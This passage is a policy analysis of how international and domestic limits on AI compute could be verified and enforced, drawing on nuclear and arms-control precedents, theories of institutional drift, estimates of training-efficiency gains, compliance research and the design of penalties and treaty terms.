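Inspectors can check a random sample of chips, as in Shavit's scheme, which makes the large number of chips less of a problem. Baker estimates that inspectors would need about 580,000 checks a year for a 90% chance of catching a violation involving 10,000 out of 2.5 billion chips. IAEA inspectors examine about 140,000 items a year, also by Baker's estimate. But the 2.5 billion figure was deliberately high. The same method gives only about 4,650 checks for the world's stock at the end of 2025, if each H100-equivalent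 is treated as a single chip.

Sampling works only for chips on the inspectors' list, so it would not find a hidden data centre, the AI equivalent of Kangson. To catch chips on their way to such a site, inspectors would need checks along the whole chip supply chain, like those Iran accepted along its nuclear supply chain. Baker suggests monitoring chip factories, data centres, storage sites, transport and the places that destroy old chips.

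Like the Soviet standby factories, an idle data centre can be restarted, but much faster. North Korea needed about five months to replace its cooling tower, whereas an operator can switch on a stored server in minutes if the site still has power and cooling. Many Chinese Bitcoin miners apparently restarted within months of the 2021 ban.

Inspectors would also have to work faster on AI than on missiles. The United States publicly accused Russia of developing a banned missile about five years after the development began. Baker judges that this was probably soon enough, because Russia had still deployed fewer than 100 of the missiles five years after the accusation. An AI training run normally takes months, so the resulting model could be in use long before a five-year investigation ended.

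Like uranium and laboratories, chips have both permitted and forbidden uses. In Iran, inspectors could measure the uranium's enrichment and check it against the 3.67% limit. No such test exists for a chip, so inspectors would depend on records of how it was used. A limit on the number of chips at a site would be closer to Iran's centrifuge limit, while a ban on certain kinds of training would be closer to the biological weapons treaty, which allowed ordinary laboratories but banned using them to make weapons.

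Restrictions on AI chips would be harder to reverse than those on nuclear programmes in one respect, because few companies can make advanced chips. North Korea mines its own uranium, and Iran made its own centrifuges, so both could rebuild what they gave up. A country that destroyed its AI chips and couldn't buy more would struggle to replace them. This difference would shrink if more countries learned to make such chips.

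Secrecy is a smaller obstacle than AI companies might expect. Countries have let inspectors and cameras near secret centrifuge designs. Under New START, a 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, inspectors counted warheads under soft covers that hid their technical features. Baker thinks similar arrangements could work for AI if researchers develop ways to check chips without exposing models or data. Persuading governments to pay for the checks may be harder. They negotiated the nuclear agreements after seeing what the weapons could do, but in 2023 Baker considered some AI risks still speculative.

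## Why restrictions weaken over time, and which terms slow it

A restriction can lose most of its effect while it stays in force and everyone obeys it. Limits can also end openly, as when North Korea expelled its nuclear inspectors and Iran announced its breaches, so other countries knew those limits had ended. Political scientists have studied how restrictions lose their effect while still in force in pensions, health insurance and labour law, and the patterns they found also fit AI restrictions.

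### Drift, layering and conversion

Restrictions can weaken through drift, in which a rule stays the same while circumstances change around it. *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (Hacker, 2004) identifies drift as one reason American social programmes protected people less and less from the 1970s on, although most had survived attempts to cut them. A compute cap drifts when better training methods let developers achieve more with the same number of operations. Drift can happen by accident, but opponents can also cause it by blocking updates, which is usually easier than winning a vote for repeal.

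Hacker's example is a clause in a 1974 American law on workplace benefits. The clause exempted employers' self-funded health plans from state regulation, and almost nobody noticed it at the time. Companies then rushed to set up such plans. To keep the exemption, they then only had to stop Congress from revising the clause, which proved relatively easy.

Mahoney and Thelen, in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, also describe layering and conversion. Layering adds new rules beside old ones, as the United States did when it kept its limits on chips for China but opened a licensing route for the H200. Conversion puts an existing rule to a new use, as Mississippi's regulator did when it treated a power plant's trailer-mounted turbines as mobile sources. Neither has to weaken a restriction. BIS used conversion to tighten its export limits when it claimed that a 2023 rule already covered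 some rented chips.

Hacker, Mahoney and Thelen all expect drift in political systems where new laws are hard to pass, but they disagree about which rules are most prone to it. Hacker links it to precise rules, because officials can't reinterpret them to suit new conditions. Mahoney and Thelen link it to rules that leave officials a lot of discretion, because officials can then neglect them. They point to the American workplace safety agency, whose results have differed widely from one president to the next under the same laws. AI restrictions can have both problems. A cap of 10^25 FLOP is precise and goes out of date, while the effect of the chip export limits depends on how many officers BIS sends abroad.

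### How fast a fixed compute cap loses force

Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10^25 FLOP, and training efficiency then improves threefold a year. After three years, a developer can get the result that once took 10^25 FLOP with a twenty-seventh of the compute:

10^25 ÷ 3^3 ≈ 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP

At 40% utilisation, that takes about 107 H100s instead of 2,900, running for 100 days. A cluster of 107 chips is far too small for a satellite search to find.

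Estimates of the real rate range from 2.1-fold to ninefold a year. Scher and Thiergart take their figure of about threefold from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) derives a 3.5-fold rate from METR's measurements of how long a task AI models can complete. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models' estimated capabilities with their training compute and estimates sixfold, or ninefold with another method that uses only leading models. The 2.1-fold estimate comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which covers only pretraining.

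| Improvement a year | Source | Compute for the same result after three years | H100s needed for 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1-fold | *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP | 312 |
| 3-fold | Scher and Thiergart | 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP | 107 |
| 3.5-fold | *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | 2.3 × 10^23 FLOP | 67 |
| 6-fold | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP | 13 |
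| 9-fold | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, leading models | 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP | 4 |

The uncertainty around these central estimates is larger than the differences between them. The sixfold estimate has a range from one, which would mean no progress, to fiftyfold. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), an analysis of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold. A sixtyfold improvement every year is hard to believe, because after three years a single H100 could match the original result in about 32 hours.

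The table probably understates how many chips a small hidden cluster would need. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, 88% of the measured efficiency gain, on a logarithmic scale, came from changes whose benefit depends on the size of the training run. The other improvements raised efficiency only about 2.6-fold over the period studied. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also warns that common estimates assume equal progress at every scale, while some evidence points to faster progress in the largest runs. Measured efficiency may have risen mainly because developers kept building bigger models. If so, a cap that stopped this growth would also slow the efficiency gains that weaken the cap.

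AI progress could speed up as AI models do more of the research. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, simulates AI progress with fixed numbers of chips and human researchers, and finds that it still enters a self-sustaining acceleration in 49% of the simulations. The largest source of uncertainty in that result is the rate of efficiency improvement, and Tadepalli finds that existing estimates of this rate differ by a factor of about ten. However, the model leaves out any shortage of chips for training and experiments, which a compute cap would create.

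Training caps also don't cover the computing that a finished model uses. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could reach a level of ability that would otherwise take 10^26 FLOP of training, if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts at each task. That would equal about four years of progress if training efficiency tripled each year. But the model needs the extra computing every time someone uses it. Barnett notes that dangerous amounts of this computing may be feasible only on large clusters, which inspectors would already be monitoring.

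### Why governments and companies break rules

A developer who trains a powerful model just below an outdated cap has broken no rule. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) mentions a similar case in which members of the whaling convention kept fully to their quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

Chayes and Chayes think governments seldom break treaties on purpose. Governments spend years negotiating treaties, so the terms usually suit them to some extent, and officials normally follow existing rules rather than reweigh the benefits each time. The two present this as a useful assumption, since nobody can measure how well countries comply in general. They trace most breaches to unclear terms, a lack of capacity, or the time that large changes take. For example, a treaty may require a government to cut sulphur dioxide emissions from power stations and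 cars by 30%. The government could pass every necessary law and still lack the experts and money to achieve the cut. It would then need help and clearer rules more than punishment.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, reply that high compliance may only mean that treaties demand little. They imagine a school orchestra that rehearses much less but makes no more mistakes, because it has switched to easier pieces. They judge a treaty by its depth of cooperation, meaning how far it makes countries depart from what they would have done without it. In their model of a trade agreement, the threat of two periods of retaliation can sustain a 5% cut in tariffs. Even permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%, because as cuts deepen, the gain from cheating grows faster than the benefit of cooperating.

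The historical examples that Downs and colleagues give fit this argument. An early agreement on nuclear missiles froze the number of American launchers on land when the United States wasn't building any more. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s demanded much more, and its members broke it repeatedly. Two American aircraft carriers weighed about 36,000 tons although the limit was 33,000, and the Japanese battleship Yamato was 95% heavier than Japan had announced, a discrepancy too large for unclear wording to explain. Downs and colleagues accept that arms agreements near the end of the Cold War brought large cuts with little enforcement. But they doubt that the cuts were as deep as they look, since the Soviet system that had built the weapons was disappearing.

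Both explanations apply to AI restrictions. Texas's environmental regulator let some permits through during the halt because its filing system was automated, which looks like a capacity problem. Smugglers allegedly showed replica servers to an American officer, a deliberate deception that clearer rules wouldn't have prevented. Downs and colleagues' argument matters most for limits on leading developers, who would give up a great deal by complying. All six companies that signed the White House Accord could keep to it without training any less, so perfect compliance would be poor evidence that they would obey a compute cap.

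### How large a penalty has to be

Downs and colleagues give a minimum for any penalty: it must cost the violator at least as much as the violation could bring in. If inspectors might miss the violation, the penalty has to be larger to make up for the chance of escape:

chance of detection × penalty > gain from the violation

A company that cares only about money and stands to gain $1 million from breaking a rule, with a 10% chance of being caught, will break it unless the penalty exceeds $10 million. If better inspections raise the chance to 50%, any penalty above $2 million is enough. At 90%, the target in the example of Shavit's inspection scheme, the threshold falls to about $1.1 million. If the authorities also confiscated the gain, a fine of just over $9 million would be enough at a 10% chance of detection.

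Fixed fines are often far smaller than the cost of delaying an AI project. Mississippi's maximum penalty for starting construction without water permits is $25,000 a day, and xAI's affiliate plans to invest $20 billion in Southaven. At 5% interest, $20 billion of finished but idle buildings and equipment would cost about $2.7 million a day, more than 100 times the penalty. The company will not spend all that money at once, and it may also worry about its reputation or future permits, but the fine alone gives it little reason to wait.

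Larger penalties have limits too. A company can't pay more than it owns, and a court may hesitate to bankrupt a large employer over one violation. A government that expects a military advantage from a forbidden model is unlikely to give it up because of a fine. Losing access to new chips might be more persuasive, as long as the government can't make its own. Raising the chance of detection avoids some of these problems because a smaller penalty can then be enough, and a court is more likely to impose it.

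Barnett classes weak enforcement as reversible and continued progress in training methods as almost impossible to reverse. A government can strengthen enforcement later by raising fines, but researchers will still know any better training methods they have found.

### Choosing the terms

The terms below would slow different kinds of weakening, and each has a cost.

| Term | What it helps to prevent | Main cost |
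|---|---|---|
| Dated milestones | Delay that nobody has to explain | A fixed date can force people to replace equipment in a hurry |
| Narrow exemptions | Growth of the exempt uses until they cover most of the capacity | More harmless users bear the burden and oppose the rule |
| Automatic adjustment of thresholds | Drift | A wrong formula makes the rule too strict or too loose |
| Funded inspectors | Neglect by later governments | Money, and access to private sites |
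| Rights for outsiders to sue | Inaction by a regulator | Slow cases, some of them against lawful projects |
| Renewal votes | Rules that nobody reviews | Opponents can end the rule by blocking one vote |
| Agreed conditions for lifting | An early or arbitrary end | A badly chosen condition may never be met |

Dated milestones are the easiest term to add, and they work best in stages. BT had to get below a 35% limit on Huawei equipment in its radio network years before it had to remove the last of it from 5G, so the regulator could see early whether the company was on course. Chayes and Chayes would add that large changes take time. If the date is impossible, the authorities have to punish people who did their best or extend the deadline, and each extension makes the next one easier to ask for.

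Exemptions need the most attention at the beginning, because the companies that use them will defend them later. BIS could probably narrow its exemption for recommender systems more easily now than after companies have planned data centres around it. But narrow exemptions spare fewer companies, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that lawmakers often use thresholds to spare some companies expensive duties and encourage innovation. Very detailed wording also creates loopholes, as Chayes and Chayes observe of the American tax code. A drafter could instead cap the total capacity that may use an exemption, or give the exemption an end date.

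The most direct way to counter the weakening of a compute cap as efficiency improves is to adjust the threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the researcher Hooker's objection that fixed compute thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". The simplest remedy is to lower the cap by a formula, such as dividing it by three every year. After three years, this cap would be 2.9 times too strict if efficiency had improved 2.1-fold a year, and eight times too loose if it had improved sixfold a year.

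The alternative to a formula is to let an official body change the number. Many treaties put technical details in an annex that the parties can change by vote without ratifying a new treaty, as the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals does. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) notes that the European Commission can already update the AI Act's FLOP threshold without full approval from Parliament, and suggests using tests of models' abilities to decide where a threshold should be. A body with this power can respond to evidence, but companies can also press it to raise the cap. One compromise would be a formula that applies unless the body publishes reasons for choosing another figure.

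Lowering the cap cannot work forever. A cap that starts at 10^25 FLOP and is cut threefold each year falls to 10^23 in a little over four years. Since 29 H100s can perform that many operations in 100 days, inspectors would then need to know where almost every chip was. Barnett therefore thinks that governments wanting to restrain AI for more than a few months would probably have to restrict some research as well. They could interview researchers regularly, but researchers might move to countries that refuse to cooperate. Restrictions on research would also be far less effective if AI models could do the research.

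Inspectors need a budget that grows with their work. By Shavit's method, 156 inspectors could check the world's stock of chips at the end of 2025 for training runs of about 10^25 FLOP. If that stock grew ninefold, the work would take about 1,400 inspectors. If each inspector cost $200,000 a year, a yearly fee of less than $2 per H100-equivalent would pay for all of them, though it would not cover legal disputes or the cost to owners of letting inspectors in. A fee written into the rule would be harder for a later government to cut quietly than an annual budget.

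The right to sue matters most when a regulator doesn't want to act, as in the NAACP's case against xAI. Mahoney and Thelen cite a more complete success. In 1964 Congress created a deliberately weak commission to fight discrimination at work, but its officials and civil rights groups brought cases to court, and broad rulings made the law against such discrimination one of the strongest in the world. Courts can also read laws more narrowly over time. Lawsuits also need evidence, and neighbours can photograph turbines but can't see how many operations a training run used. A right to sue over a compute cap would therefore be of little use unless developers had to publish records. Opponents of data centres could also use lawsuits to delay projects that comply with every rule.

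Renewal votes make a legislature review a restriction before it goes out of date, but they also let opponents end the restriction by blocking its renewal. If a cap is permanent, opponents who block an update only leave the outdated cap in place. Supporters who expect deadlock would do better with a compulsory review after which the restriction continues unless the legislature votes to end it. For a local pause meant to last a year, a firm end date is fairer to developers waiting for permits, and a city can still vote to extend the pause.

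Conditions for lifting a restriction should name who decides whether they have been met. The Texas governor's office allowed permits to be issued before the required audit was complete, and OpenAI alone judged whether its safeguards were good enough. An outside evaluator or a court would be harder to influence but might take longer. Passing a particular test can be a poor condition for letting a developer resume, because its engineers then have a reason to train the model for that test, and the result may reveal less about whether the model is safe.

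### When a restriction should lapse

Some restrictions ought to weaken. A pause that protects an overloaded grid has no purpose once the grid has enough capacity, and neither does a pause for writing zoning rules once those rules are in force. Keeping either one longer costs developers and their customers money without protecting anyone.

Compute thresholds can also stay in force after the reasons for them no longer hold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the compute used for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year and has probably passed 10^26 FLOP. If that continues, the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP will cover more and more models, including some no longer near the frontier. If experience shows that many of these are harmless, their developers would be paying for safety evaluations with little benefit, and raising the threshold would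 be reasonable. But as training improves, the same amount of compute will produce more capable models, so regulators need to look at what the models can do before they raise it.

Drift loosens a cap at a speed nobody chooses. With efficiency improving anywhere from twofold to ninefold a year, the cap could lose 90% of its force in about three years or in little more than one. Someone who thinks society will gradually learn to handle stronger models might still welcome drift as a slow way of lifting the cap. A published schedule for raising the cap would achieve the same purpose and let governments stop if the models proved dangerous.

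A government that no longer wants a restriction should repeal it promptly rather than leave it in law but unenforced, as BIS did with the AI Diffusion Rule. Otherwise, anyone who reads only the regulations will think the restriction still applies.
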